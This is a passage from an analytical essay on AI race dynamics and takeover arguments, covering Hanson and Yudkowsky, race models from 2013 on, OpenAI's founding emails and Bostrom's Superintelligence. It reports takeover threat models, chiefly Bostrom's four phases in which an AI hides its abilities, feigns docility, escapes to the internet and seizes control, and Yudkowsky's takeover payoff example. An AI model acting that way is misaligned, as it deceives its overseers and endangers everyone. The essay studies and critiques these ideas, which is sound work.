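- Progress is steep. A competitor can pull ahead through compound growth if all keep their technology to themselves, but not if they share it.
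- Progress has cliffs. However much the competitors share, the next discovery may give one of them the option of taking over the world.

Expectations can create a winner-take-all contest only when progress is steep, he argued. He thought this probably described nanotechnology, but that AI had cliffs.

That argument answers Hanson only if competitors can tell steep progress from a sudden jump before the jump happens. A government that wrongly expects a jump will hoard its advances and race, creating the contest that sharing would have avoided. But if the jump is real, a government that shares everything may lose.

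Yudkowsky also gave a numerical example in which an AI with goals hostile or indifferent to human welfare has gained a decisive first-mover advantage. Trading with humans is worth 10 to the AI, and taking over the universe is worth 1,000. If failure is worth nothing, the AI should attempt a takeover whenever its chance of success exceeds 1 percent. But the example begins when the AI already has its advantage, so it has no bearing on Hanson's main question of how the AI got it.

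If the first AI does gain control, the outcome depends on its goals. Yudkowsky used the term "Friendly AI" for a system whose goals are good for people and stay that way as it improves. He proposed that such an AI should pursue what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Rival projects would then have less reason to fight over whose politics the AI should serve.

### Strategies for everyone, for a majority, or for one project

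In his chapter for the *Global Catastrophic Risks* collection, Yudkowsky drew practical conclusions from this view. He sorted proposals for reducing the danger by how many people have to cooperate:

- A unanimous strategy fails if even one person or small group defects. A worldwide halt to AI research would be an example.
- A majoritarian strategy needs most people in some large group, such as voters or legislators, to act in a certain way. A law could require researchers to report how they keep their systems safe, for instance.
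- A local strategy needs only one team with enough talent, money and determination.

Yudkowsky considered unanimous strategies hopeless. He thought majoritarian ones would take decades of political work and would help only if no single bad AI could cause a global catastrophe. Local strategies seemed the most practical to him. He wrote that raising a hundred million dollars is difficult but vastly easier than changing global politics.

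A local strategy is theoretically possible because of what Yudkowsky called the first-mover effect. If the first AI past some threshold can destroy humanity and can also prevent later AIs from doing so, one project needs to build a Friendly AI only once, before anyone else builds an AI to a lower standard. Yudkowsky planned around this case because he considered sharp jumps in intelligence likely. He did not share Drexler's hope for defensive shields, noting that guns came centuries before bulletproof vests. He wanted Friendly AI to arrive before nanotechnology and help deal with it.

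Yudkowsky defended his plan, which prepared for a sudden jump in AI capability, as the safer bet. He argued that if no jump came, the technical work would still be useful and people could switch to making most AIs Friendly, while a plan designed for slow growth would fail catastrophically if a jump did come. This is a good reason to do safety research early. It is a weaker reason to try to be first, because several groups that each think they must win may rush one another, and that would be harmful even if the jump never came.

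### What later AI development showed

Both sides could find some support in the success of deep learning, in which large neural networks learn from data. In 2017, Yudkowsky cited DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which had learned Go from the rules alone and within days surpassed the version that had beaten a world champion. With a fairly simple design, it had overtaken centuries of human knowledge of the game. Hanson replied that Go is one narrow task, and that he would be more impressed by a system that learned a wide range of tasks this way.

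Language models have since come close to meeting that test. One general design, trained mostly to predict text, can now write software, translate, and prove theorems. This counts against Hanson's idea that people would have to improve thousands of modules one by one. So does the speed of progress, since in 2014 he still thought that software might need centuries to rival human abilities. But the models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so content mattered as much as he said, although he wrongly expected that programmers would have to put it in piece by piece.

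Yudkowsky did not foresee this route either. His chapter described neural networks as opaque and unsuited to Friendly AI, and he feared that powerful, publicly available methods would be good enough to build dangerous AI but not safe AI. That worry now looks more accurate than his picture of a mind that needed few resources and was taught by a few programmers. In 2021 he wrote that deep learning had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than in the picture he had defended against Hanson. He took this as a sign that reality could be more extreme than his own forecasts. His point about speed is fair, but Hanson's main objection was to the claim that one project would leave the others behind.

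The record so far favours Hanson on that objection. Researchers published the main methods, and competing companies adopted them. Training a leading model costs far more than a hundred million dollars, which must come from investors or customers, and requires chips from a handful of suppliers. AI developers depend on the rest of the economy much as Hanson expected, and none has outgrown it.

However, AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, the feedback loop that Engelbart's team never had. Hanson's 2014 argument allows for such loops, but he wrote that they give a project little advantage if they work almost as well outside it as inside. Several companies now have a loop of this kind, so they could all speed up together, a possibility that the AI researcher Paul Christiano later developed in detail. The outcome could be different if one developer's research system became much better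 than the others' and the developer kept it to itself, as UberTool planned to do with its tools.

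## The 2013 model "Racing to the precipice"

Hanson warned in 2008 that groups who expect a winner-take-all contest can bring one about. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out how such a contest could also make the winner careless. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The teams may take enormous risks even though none of them wants a disaster.

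### The set-up

The model has five parts:

- There are n teams. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ (the Greek letter mu), with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions).
- A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
- The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is equally bad for everyone.
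- A team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe AI at 1 − e. The number e is "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster.

Full precautions always lower a team's score by one point, so µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ = 1, the weakest possible team could match the strongest by dropping all its precautions, but if µ = 10, doing so closes only a tenth of the gap.

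Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. They did this for three cases: no team knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, and every team knows every team's.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

With no information, the teams have no reason to behave differently, so they all choose the same safety level, s. Suppose one team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

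1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ.
2. If it wins instead of a rival, it gets s rather than (1 − e)s, a gain of se. The expected benefit of the cut is therefore εse/µ.
3. The team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and its AI would now be less safe by ε. The expected cost is ε/n.
4. In equilibrium the benefit equals the cost, so se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en).

"Racing to the precipice" includes a case in which teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Each team then chooses a safety level s = µ/(ne), where n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them, and µ is the importance of capability relative to safety precautions. If µ/(ne) is more than 1, the teams take full precautions (s = 1). The risk of disaster is 1 − s, so two bitter enemies (e = 1) with µ = 1 face a risk of one half. More teams raise the risk because each is less likely to win, and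 so has less reason to care how safe its own AI would be.

Armstrong and colleagues thought the assumption that a team doesn't know its own capability was close to the real situation in AI at the time, since organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would lead to it.

### When teams know their own capability

A team with capability x now wins if all of its n − 1 rivals are weaker, which has a probability of (x/µ) to the power n − 1. A weak team seldom wins, so it loses little by making its rare victories more dangerous. A strong team has more to lose. Balancing benefit and cost as before gives

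s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

again with a maximum of 1. For two teams with e = 1, each team's safety level is half its capability. If µ = 1, even the strongest possible team chooses only 0.5, the level that everyone chose when nobody knew anything, and all the others choose less. The winner's capability averages two thirds, so its safety averages one third, and the risk of disaster is 67 percent.

The general formula for the risk, when µ is below en − e + 1, is

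1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)).

For larger µ, it is (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ).

### When everyone knows everything

With public information, only the gap ∆ between the best two teams matters. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by going below s − ∆, for a payoff of at most s − ∆. If the second team lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The leader is secure when these two payoffs are equal, at s = ∆/e.

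Suppose the gap is 0.3 and e = 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its rival would choose just under 0.2 and win. The leader therefore chooses 0.3, because the rival would then have to drop every precaution to win and would gain nothing. If e = 0.5, the leader can safely choose 0.6, because the rival minds losing less.

When µ is below e, the risk is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)). When µ is larger, the formula has an extra term, (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ), because some leaders are already far enough ahead to take full precautions. The formulas give these risks of disaster:

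| Teams | Enmity (e) | Capability range (µ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

### Information and secrecy

In this model, teams are always at least as safe when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, as when they have that information. A team without it has to set its precautions for an average situation. If teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones see that they would almost certainly lose the race if they were cautious. If teams know everyone's capabilities, two that are nearly level see that a small cut in precautions will decide the winner.

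As capability becomes more important, private information becomes much safer than public. Under private information, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, which requires every team to be weak. Under public information, a close second team is enough to make the winner dangerous. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 10, the risk is about 1 percent if capabilities are private and 10 percent if they are public. More teams usually mean more danger, but with µ = 10 and private information, five teams are safer than two because at least one of the five is likely to be strong.

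These results do not support secrecy in general. Teams that hide their progress from each other still know their own, so secrecy can only replace public information with private information. In the table, that change makes no difference in the first row, helps in the second, and hurts in the third, where the teams are less hostile. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested more sharing in some conditions and more secrecy in others. They also noted that secrecy can get in the way of the trust that agreements need.

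The effect of disclosure also depends on the actual gap in capability. If two teams are enemies, µ = 2, and the leader's capability is 1.5, the leader's safety level is 0.75 when capabilities are private. If both teams learn that the rival's capability is 0.3, the leader can take full precautions, but if it is 1.4, the leader lowers its safety level to 0.1.

The information in the model is only about capability. The model does not include other kinds of openness, such as publishing a safety technique, reporting an accident or letting inspectors check a team's precautions.

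### What the model takes for granted

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the first AI would be very powerful, citing Good and Chalmers. They did not separately model the front-runner's research speeding up, its conversion of AI into money or weapons, whether governments would resist, or how long the winner's position would last. The model includes all of these in the value of winning. It takes as a premise that the front-runner may win everything, an idea Bostrom argued for at length the next year. Of the seven steps in the takeover story, only control has its own variable, s, which covers whether the AI causes a disaster but not whose orders a safe AI would follow.

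In the model, exactly one team wins, and what the losers do afterwards doesn't matter. The teams choose their safety level once, so a team can't slow down when its rival does or punish a rival that speeds up. Teams can't steal or sabotage a rival's work, or check that a rival is keeping a promise. Capability is fixed, and each unit of safety reduces speed by the same amount. That last assumption is doubtful for commercial AI, because a system that behaves unpredictably is harder to sell.

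The equations prove that a race of this form can end in a disaster that every team wanted to avoid, even if no team is reckless or mistaken. They are not evidence that AI development has this form.

### Adding luck

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their two-competitor version, a higher score only improves the odds of winning, and how much depends on how "decisive" the race is. A competitor whose score is 0.3 higher wins 57 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 1, 86 percent at 6, and almost always at 20.

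Luck makes the race safer in most cases, because cutting corners no longer guarantees a win. It also affects whether public information is more dangerous than private. In the example Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, public information was more dangerous when decisiveness was above about 6, and safer below that. Near-ties cause most of the danger under public information, and a little luck greatly weakens the temptation to cut corners in a near-tie. The 2013 warning about open information therefore applies mainly to races in which everyone can tell exactly what it takes to win.

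They illustrated this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily and in secret. This fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would explain much of the change by itself.

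"Racing to the precipice" also considers races in which the loser runs dangerous tests too. Both sides then take fewer precautions, because each bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit.

A large lead may not be reassuring either. In the 2013 model with public information, a bigger gap always makes the leader safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models the race over time, and there the effect of a bigger gap depends on hostility. Moderately hostile laggards hold back unless they catch up, but when hostility is high, a bigger gap raises the risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary.

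### When holding back pays

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, gave two states a simpler choice. Each can pause, which makes its AI completely safe, or race, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The cost of catastrophe, C, is measured against the value of a safe win, so C = 2 means that catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. Depending on C and the gap, the states end up in one of four "worlds":

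- Preemption: both race.
- Trust: both will pause if each expects the other to, but otherwise both race.
- Subversion: the front-runner pauses and the laggard races.
- Safe Harmony: both pause.

Their formulas give the levels of fear, C, at which the states move from one world to another. If neither state is ahead, the winner takes everything and luck matters little, both race when C is below about 1.6. They are in the Trust world when C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, and above that both pause whatever the other does. If C = 2 and one state is far enough ahead to win 88 percent of the time when both pause, they are in the Subversion world.

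The large cost of catastrophe, which Roussel and colleagues presented as a departure from the 2013 model, is mathematically the same as low enmity. With a winner-take-all prize, e = 1/(1 + C), so a catastrophe nine times as bad as victory is good gives an enmity of 0.1. Teams in the 2013 model can therefore have low enmity without liking each other, as long as they fear disaster enough. Calling the safe option a moratorium is also a problem, because one of the two states still builds superintelligence when both "pause". The model therefore supports careful development more directly than it supports a ban.

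Fear of disaster doesn't make players more cautious in every model. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the catastrophe would be, because the shared loss cancels out when each player compares its options. The models differ in what a player expects to achieve by holding back. If a player expects its rival to release an equally dangerous system anyway, the size of the disaster gives it no reason to wait.

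Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, brought in spying, theft, sabotage and verification. They argued that rivals who can spy on a project can steal enough to keep up, while those who cannot may attack it before it finishes. They also doubted that a large project could stay hidden, because outsiders can observe its data centres, energy use and supply chains.

Katzke and Futerman described the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a side does better by holding back if it thinks the other is more than 11 percent likely to do the same, so even quite poor verification could work. But if the lone racer got 12 instead of 2, each side would do better by racing, whatever the other did. The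 numbers rest on their argument that even the winner of a race would probably face war, loss of control or tyranny at home.

In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) modeled two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and there is danger only while the leading firm is ahead of it. A disaster ends both firms' profits. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, they can keep pace with safety research, and all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium. In between, either outcome can last. In one example from this middle range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced too, so a firm that only wants profit won't slow down alone.

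Openness helps sustain restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Firms can hide their newest systems until they deploy them, and a longer delay makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of danger, firms can sustain restraint only if the delay is short enough. Teams in the 2013 model can use knowledge of a rival's position only to decide how much to skimp on safety, whereas firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can also respond to a rival that breaks away, and the prospect of that response discourages the rival from trying.

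### Early attempts to soften the race

OpenAI's founders discussed similar problems while setting up a new competitor. In May 2015, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In February 2016, Musk, by then a competitor, complained about what he called the "one mind to rule the world philosophy" of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

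In the 2013 model, starting another team to prevent the wrong one from winning increases the risk of disaster. With no information, e = 1 and µ = 1, going from two teams to three raises that risk from 50 to 67 percent. But the model assumes that all safe victories by rivals are equally bad, while the founders cared a great deal about who won.

In 2017, OpenAI's founders began to worry about one another while negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk wanted to be chief executive and to have initial control of it. On 20 September, Ilya Sutskever wrote in an email for himself and Greg Brockman that OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Musk was concerned that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create such a dictatorship. Sutskever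 and Brockman shared the concern, but objected to a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough.

OpenAI (2024) published this exchange while Musk was suing the company, and the selection of emails favors its side. It includes an earlier email in which Musk said his control would "change quickly" and that he expected to end up with about a quarter of the influence on a larger board. Even so, the emails show that the people building AI took the takeover story seriously enough to argue about voting rights because of it.

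In January 2018, Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI should communicate a "better red than dead" outlook and would not be willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". In the model's terms, Brockman was saying that enmity is below 1, since losing would be better than a disaster. In the same email, he proposed custom chips, a massive data centre and growth to 900 employees by the end of 2020.

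In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made a promise based on this outlook. It was concerned about a late race "without time for adequate safety precautions", so if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

If a front-runner believed such a promise, it would have one fewer competitor and less reason to cut corners. But OpenAI would decide whether the other project was safe enough and close enough to building AGI, and left the details to case-by-case agreements. The promise could also increase the danger that had worried the founders in 2017, because helping the front-runner makes an accident less likely but also extends its lead over everyone else.

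In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI later cited the clause as part of how it had aligned its incentives with a good outcome. Altman's *Our principles* (2026) did not repeat it, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman wrote instead that there would be periods when OpenAI needed to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Such collaboration could involve more developers than the old promise did, but Altman didn't specify what would trigger it or commit OpenAI to letting anyone else finish first.

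## Bostrom's 2014 argument that the front-runner may win everything

The 2013 race model assumed that the first powerful AI would win everything. Bostrom (2014) tried to justify that assumption in *Superintelligence*. Chapter 4 covers how fast an AI might go from human level to superintelligence, chapter 5 whether one project would come out far ahead, and chapter 6 how a superintelligence could take control of the world. Bostrom wrote in the preface that many points in the book were probably wrong, though he thought the alternatives in the literature were substantially worse.

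### What sets the speed of a takeoff

Bostrom started from one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom called his equation only qualitative until someone specifies how to measure its quantities. Recalcitrance can change as work proceeds. A jigsaw puzzle, for example, starts out easy with the corners and edges, gets harder, and becomes easy again when few pieces are left.

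Bostrom argued that recalcitrance might be low just when an AI reaches human level. Researchers might be missing a single idea, and the system could leap past human level as soon as someone finds it. Or an AI might contain a general reasoning component that improves for years with no visible effect, because its answers are still worse than the specialised components' answers. Once its answers are better, the whole system would start to improve at that component's pace.

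An AI could also become more capable by learning more. Bostrom imagined a system that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at machine speed, and finishes the Library of Congress within a few weeks. He noted that this gain is available only if the AI reaches human level before absorbing the material. Language models instead learned from much of the internet while they were still far below human level, so most of this gain came early.

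Bostrom's other reason was hardware. If the first human-level program ran on a personal computer, a million dollars would buy thousands of times as much computing power. If it needed an expensive supercomputer, scaling it up would be much harder, and he gave this as one reason he couldn't rule out a slow takeoff. Today's AI is closer to the supercomputer case, although a data centre that has trained a model can then run a great many copies of it.

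Optimization power would probably grow too. At first people supply it, and a promising system attracts more money and researchers. Later the system may pass what Bostrom called the crossover, the point beyond which it contributes more to its own improvement than its project and the rest of the world combined. After that, each gain in ability also adds to the effort behind the next gain.

He worked through two cases, writing I for the system's intelligence:

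- Recalcitrance is a constant, k, and all the effort comes from the system itself. Then dI/dt = I/k, and intelligence grows exponentially.
- Recalcitrance falls as the system improves, in proportion to 1/I. While people supply a steady effort, c, the equation is dI/dt = cI, and Bostrom set c so that capability doubles every 18 months. At the crossover the system's own effort equals c, and the equation becomes dI/dt = (c + I)I. The next doubling takes 7.5 months. Within 17.9 months of the crossover the system is a thousand times as capable, and at 18 months the formula gives infinity, so physical limits would have to intervene before then.

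The result depends heavily on the assumption about recalcitrance. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, a system twice as capable is also twice as hard to improve. The growing effort and the growing difficulty then cancel out, and intelligence rises by the same amount every month. A system can therefore pass the crossover and do nearly all the work of improving itself without an intelligence explosion. Bostrom called his two cases illustrations and claimed only that the feedback tends to make a takeoff faster than it would otherwise be.

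Bostrom thought that a takeoff, if it came, would probably be explosive. He admitted that this had no historical precedent. The nearest parallels are the Agricultural Revolution, which took centuries or millennia, and the Industrial Revolution, which took decades or centuries.

The speed of the takeoff determines what people can do in response. In a slow takeoff, governments could negotiate treaties and try one policy after another. In a moderate one, which takes months or years, they could use existing institutions but would not have time to build new ones. In a fast one, the outcome would depend entirely on earlier preparations, and the takeoff might be over before anybody noticed anything unusual.

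### How a lead becomes a gap

If a takeoff lasts only days, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it together. For takeoffs of intermediate length, the outcome depends on how long leads usually are, so Bostrom looked at technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union. The second superpower trailed the first by about 49 months on the fission bomb, 36 on the hydrogen bomb, 4 on satellites, 1 on human spaceflight, 4 on intercontinental missiles and 60 on missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads.

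All six come from a single rivalry over large pieces of hardware. Bostrom thought that mathematical inventions might be a closer match for AI, and his example was public-key cryptography. Academics published its two central ideas in 1976 and 1978, but British government cryptographers had known them since the early 1970s. So a lead of several years in pure ideas is possible and can be kept secret, though this one brought Britain nowhere near world domination.

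Two projects can overlap in time and still end up far apart in capability. In Bostrom's example, a takeoff lasts twelve months, nine before the crossover and three after it, and the front-runner starts six months ahead. The front-runner reaches strong superintelligence, far beyond the combined intellect of humanity, in month 12. Its rival doesn't reach the crossover until month 15. Bostrom compared the projects to cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap grows once the leader passes the top and speeds down the other side.

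Simple arithmetic, not Bostrom's own, illustrates how strong this effect can be. If capability doubles every T weeks and both projects follow the same path, a 13-week lead makes the front-runner 2^(13/T) times as capable as its rival. The last column of the table shows the front-runner's remaining advantage if the rival cuts the lead to 3 weeks.

| Capability doubles every | Gap with a 13-week lead | Gap with a 3-week lead |
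|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.2 times | 1.04 times |
| Month | about 8 times | 1.6 times |
| Week | 8,192 times | 8 times |

A three-month lead is a modest commercial advantage if AI capability doubles every year. But if it doubles every week, that lead might bring control of the world, and so might any method of catching up by a few weeks.

### What could narrow the gap

Followers can copy the front-runner's work, which is usually quicker than inventing. A government can also tax a front-runner, break it up as a monopoly or take it over. Bostrom compared the benefit of imitation to cycling behind a leader who is slowed by a headwind and shelters those behind. But a project that falls too far back may lose this benefit, as a cyclist would lose the shelter, because it no longer understands what the leader is doing. The leader may also have moved to a new kind of system on which its later inventions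 depend, and it might be able to stop information leaks or sabotage its rivals.

These are good reasons to think a large gap could last. They do much less to explain how the gap becomes large, because they apply only to a follower that is already far behind. Grace pointed out that most of the improvement before the crossover comes from outside the system, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving at a similar pace during that period. If so, the front-runner would have to pull away mainly after the crossover.

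Bostrom thought that a follower might need many months to switch to a better approach even if it could watch the front-runner closely. A reader in Grace's group, posting as Larks, asked why a rival with access to the leader's code couldn't just run it. Another reader, Daniel Filan, answered that the rival might take a while to accept that its own method was losing, and that the code might not suit the rival's computers. Neither obstacle looks likely to delay a determined government for long. If rivals can steal finished systems, the 3-week column is a better guide than the 13-week one.

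An AI might also be better than a human organisation at keeping secrets. Companies lose trade secrets because their employees have their own interests, and a competitor can hire or bribe them. The parts of an AI system need not have separate interests, so Bostrom expected it to grow without the usual inefficiency of large organisations and to pursue long-range secret plans. This advantage comes only once the AI does most of the work, because until then the project has as many people who could leak its secrets as any other laboratory.

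### How large the winner would be, and who would notice

Bostrom could not say how large the winning project would be. An AI that needed thousands of carefully tuned parts would require a big organisation, but if it depended on getting a few principles right, a small team or even one person might make the last breakthrough, especially if earlier researchers had published most of the necessary work.

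Bostrom thought such a project might be discovered. He expected a government that saw a takeoff coming to nationalise any promising project on its territory. A powerful state might also go after foreign projects through espionage, bribery, kidnapping or war, and destroy what it could not acquire. A government could keep track of the front-runner by watching only the few best-funded projects. He thought stopping everybody would be much harder, because AI research needed only a personal computer. Larks noted that this difference encourages an arms race, because a government can outspend small teams more easily than it can find and ban them all.

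In 2014, intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard for AI projects. Bostrom gave several reasons why they might go on missing them:

- A secret project could pose as ordinary software development, and only skilled people reading the code would see through it.
- Some breakthroughs give no warning.
- The subject might become taboo for officials, or respectable scientists might avoid it because of its association with hype.
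- Industry might lobby against any suggestion that its products were dangerous.

Even a correct warning may fail to convince its recipient. Leó Szilárd got Eugene Wigner to persuade Albert Einstein to sign a letter asking President Roosevelt to look into an atomic bomb, but Roosevelt still had doubts after the project had reached full scale.

Bostrom's account therefore closely links concealment and weak resistance. States have the means to stop a front-runner and good reason to use them, so the front-runner wins only if they fail to understand what is happening or the takeoff is too fast for them to act. He said a total intelligence failure was possible, and more likely if the breakthrough came soon, before the issue was well known. The issue has since become better known, and politicians in many countries now discuss superintelligence openly.

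Countries might also build the first superintelligence together. Bostrom pointed to the International Space Station, the Human Genome Project and the Large Hadron Collider, but the main motive for those projects was to share costs. A partner in a joint AI project might secretly use its results in a national one. At the Reykjavík summit in 1986, Ronald Reagan offered to share the technology of his planned missile defence with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev replied that the Americans would not share even their milking machines, and he did not believe the offer.

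### The American nuclear monopoly

Bostrom considered whether a project with a decisive strategic advantage would use it. The closest historical case he could find was the United States between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had nuclear weapons. He described two ways the country might have turned this monopoly into a singleton.

One option was force. The United States could have built up its arsenal and threatened to destroy the industry of any country that started a nuclear programme. Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, and the mathematician John von Neumann advocated launching or threatening a first strike.

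The other was a bargain, and the United States tried a version of it in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, it would have given up its nuclear monopoly, and an international agency under the United Nations would have controlled nuclear technology and the mining of uranium and thorium. The permanent members of the Security Council would have lost their vetoes on nuclear matters, so that no great power could block penalties against itself. Stalin rejected the plan because he saw that the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies.

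The plan's failure suggests that a temporary advantage is hard to turn into a permanent agreement. Stalin could refuse at little risk, because the United States was not ready to attack and his own scientists tested a bomb three years later. A front-runner whose lead grew every week would have more bargaining power, but its rivals would also have more reason to strike before they fell hopelessly behind.

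### Why an AI might be readier to take over

Bostrom thought that several things hold people back from seizing world power, and that an AI might lack all of them.

Most people and governments benefit less and less from additional wealth or territory. Few people would stake everything they own on a coin toss that might double it, and few states would accept a 90 percent chance of losing all their territory for a 10 percent chance of having ten times as much. An AI's goals might not have diminishing returns, which would make a risky grab for power more attractive. Many people also refuse to do certain things whatever the reward, and they know that revolutions often turn out differently than promised. A superintelligence might predict the outcome better.

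Conspirators also have to worry about each other, while an AI that is a single agent does not. In Bostrom's example, sixty members of a group of a hundred can seize power and exclude the other forty. But then thirty-five of the sixty could exclude the other twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five could exclude the other fifteen. Anyone who foresees this has a reason to defend the existing rules.

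Finally, a nuclear war for world domination would have done almost unthinkable harm, even when only one side had the bomb. Bostrom asked readers to imagine a country so far ahead that it could disarm all others at the press of a button, without hurting anybody. Humans would be tempted to do this too, so this part of the argument depends on the size of the gap and not on whether the winner is human.

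The rest of the comparison shows only that an AI would not necessarily share human restraint. Developers train their systems on human writing and try to give them rules about what they must never do. The systems may therefore have some of the scruples that Bostrom's argument leaves out, though they may not if these efforts work only on the surface. Bostrom explained why he expected an AI to want power at all in chapter 7, where he argued that resources and self-preservation are useful for almost any goal.

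### The takeover in four phases

In chapter 6, Bostrom described how an AI with no equal could take over against its makers' wishes:

1. Before criticality: researchers build a "seed AI" that can improve itself. At first the programmers do most of the work.
2. Self-improvement: the AI becomes better at designing AI than they are. An intelligence explosion follows, and the AI acquires whatever other skills it lacks.
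3. Covert preparation: the AI makes a long-term plan and hides its abilities. It may pretend to be docile, talk its keepers into giving it internet access or break out by hacking. It then earns or steals money, buys computing power and finds people or machines to act for it.
4. Open action: the AI no longer needs secrecy. It might kill everyone at once with weapons that it has spread around the world unnoticed, or destroy the human habitat by covering the Earth with power plants and factories.

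Bostrom warned readers not to fixate on the details, since a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any a person could invent. To show how software could gain physical power, he used Yudkowsky's mail-order DNA scheme. He believed that one gullible human helper would be enough, because a superintelligence's power "resides in its brain, not its hands."

Here the AI hides from its own project, whereas Chapter 5 was largely about a project hiding from governments. The AI can do this without a conspiracy among the staff, but only if the programmers can't tell what it is thinking, even as its abilities grow rapidly.

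To explain how the AI would turn intelligence into control, Bostrom listed six "superpowers": intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. He defined them relative to everyone else's abilities, so an AI has the hacking superpower only if it is much better at hacking than its opponents. For intelligence amplification, technology research and economic productivity, it must substantially exceed the rest of civilisation combined. An AI with such powers could hardly fail to take over, because the definitions already assume an enormous gap. The list therefore describes what an AI could do after pulling far ahead, but gives no independent reason to expect that one will.

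At the end of the chapter, Bostrom wrote that a fast or moderate takeoff would *likely* give one project a decisive strategic advantage. This is a stronger claim about moderate takeoffs than he made in chapter 5, where he called that outcome "a serious possibility".

### How little a lasting singleton needs

Bostrom also asked how capable a singleton must be to last. He defined a "wise-singleton sustainability threshold", which a system exceeds if it could colonise and re-engineer a large part of the accessible universe without any intelligent opposition. "Wise" means patient and careful about risks to its own survival.

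Bad luck can wipe out a civilisation below this threshold, but a wise singleton above it would almost certainly keep growing. Bostrom thought the threshold was surprisingly low. If present-day humanity were united and careful, it would be above the threshold, because it could postpone dangerous technologies for as long as necessary and improve its education and decision-making first. Even people with stone axes may have been above it twenty thousand years ago, since they had an excellent chance of surviving until now.

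A singleton could preserve its goals as it spread by sending out self-copying space probes that check their software for errors each time they reproduce, to prevent mutations. Probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach about six billion billion stars before the expansion of the universe put the rest out of range.

This argues only that nature would not bring a singleton down. Most governments fall to rivals, rebels or their own quarrels, which Bostrom's definition excludes by requiring that the singleton have no opponents and be well coordinated internally. A single AI with stable goals might meet that requirement, but a group of people controlling an AI would still face the problem of the hundred conspirators.

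### Christiano's reply

In October 2014, Paul Christiano wrote a short response for Grace's reading group. He argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a better method still does research more slowly than the rest of the world unless the method is good enough to make up for the group's size. The group generally gains most by selling or leasing its technology, because the technology is more useful when more people use it. Anyone who expects AI to give one group a decisive advantage must therefore explain why AI is unusual.

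Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the world. World output was then about 80 trillion dollars a year, so even then the team would produce only about an eighth as much as everyone else. With a 1,000-fold gain, he wrote, the team would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He considered a jump of this size conceivable but unlikely.

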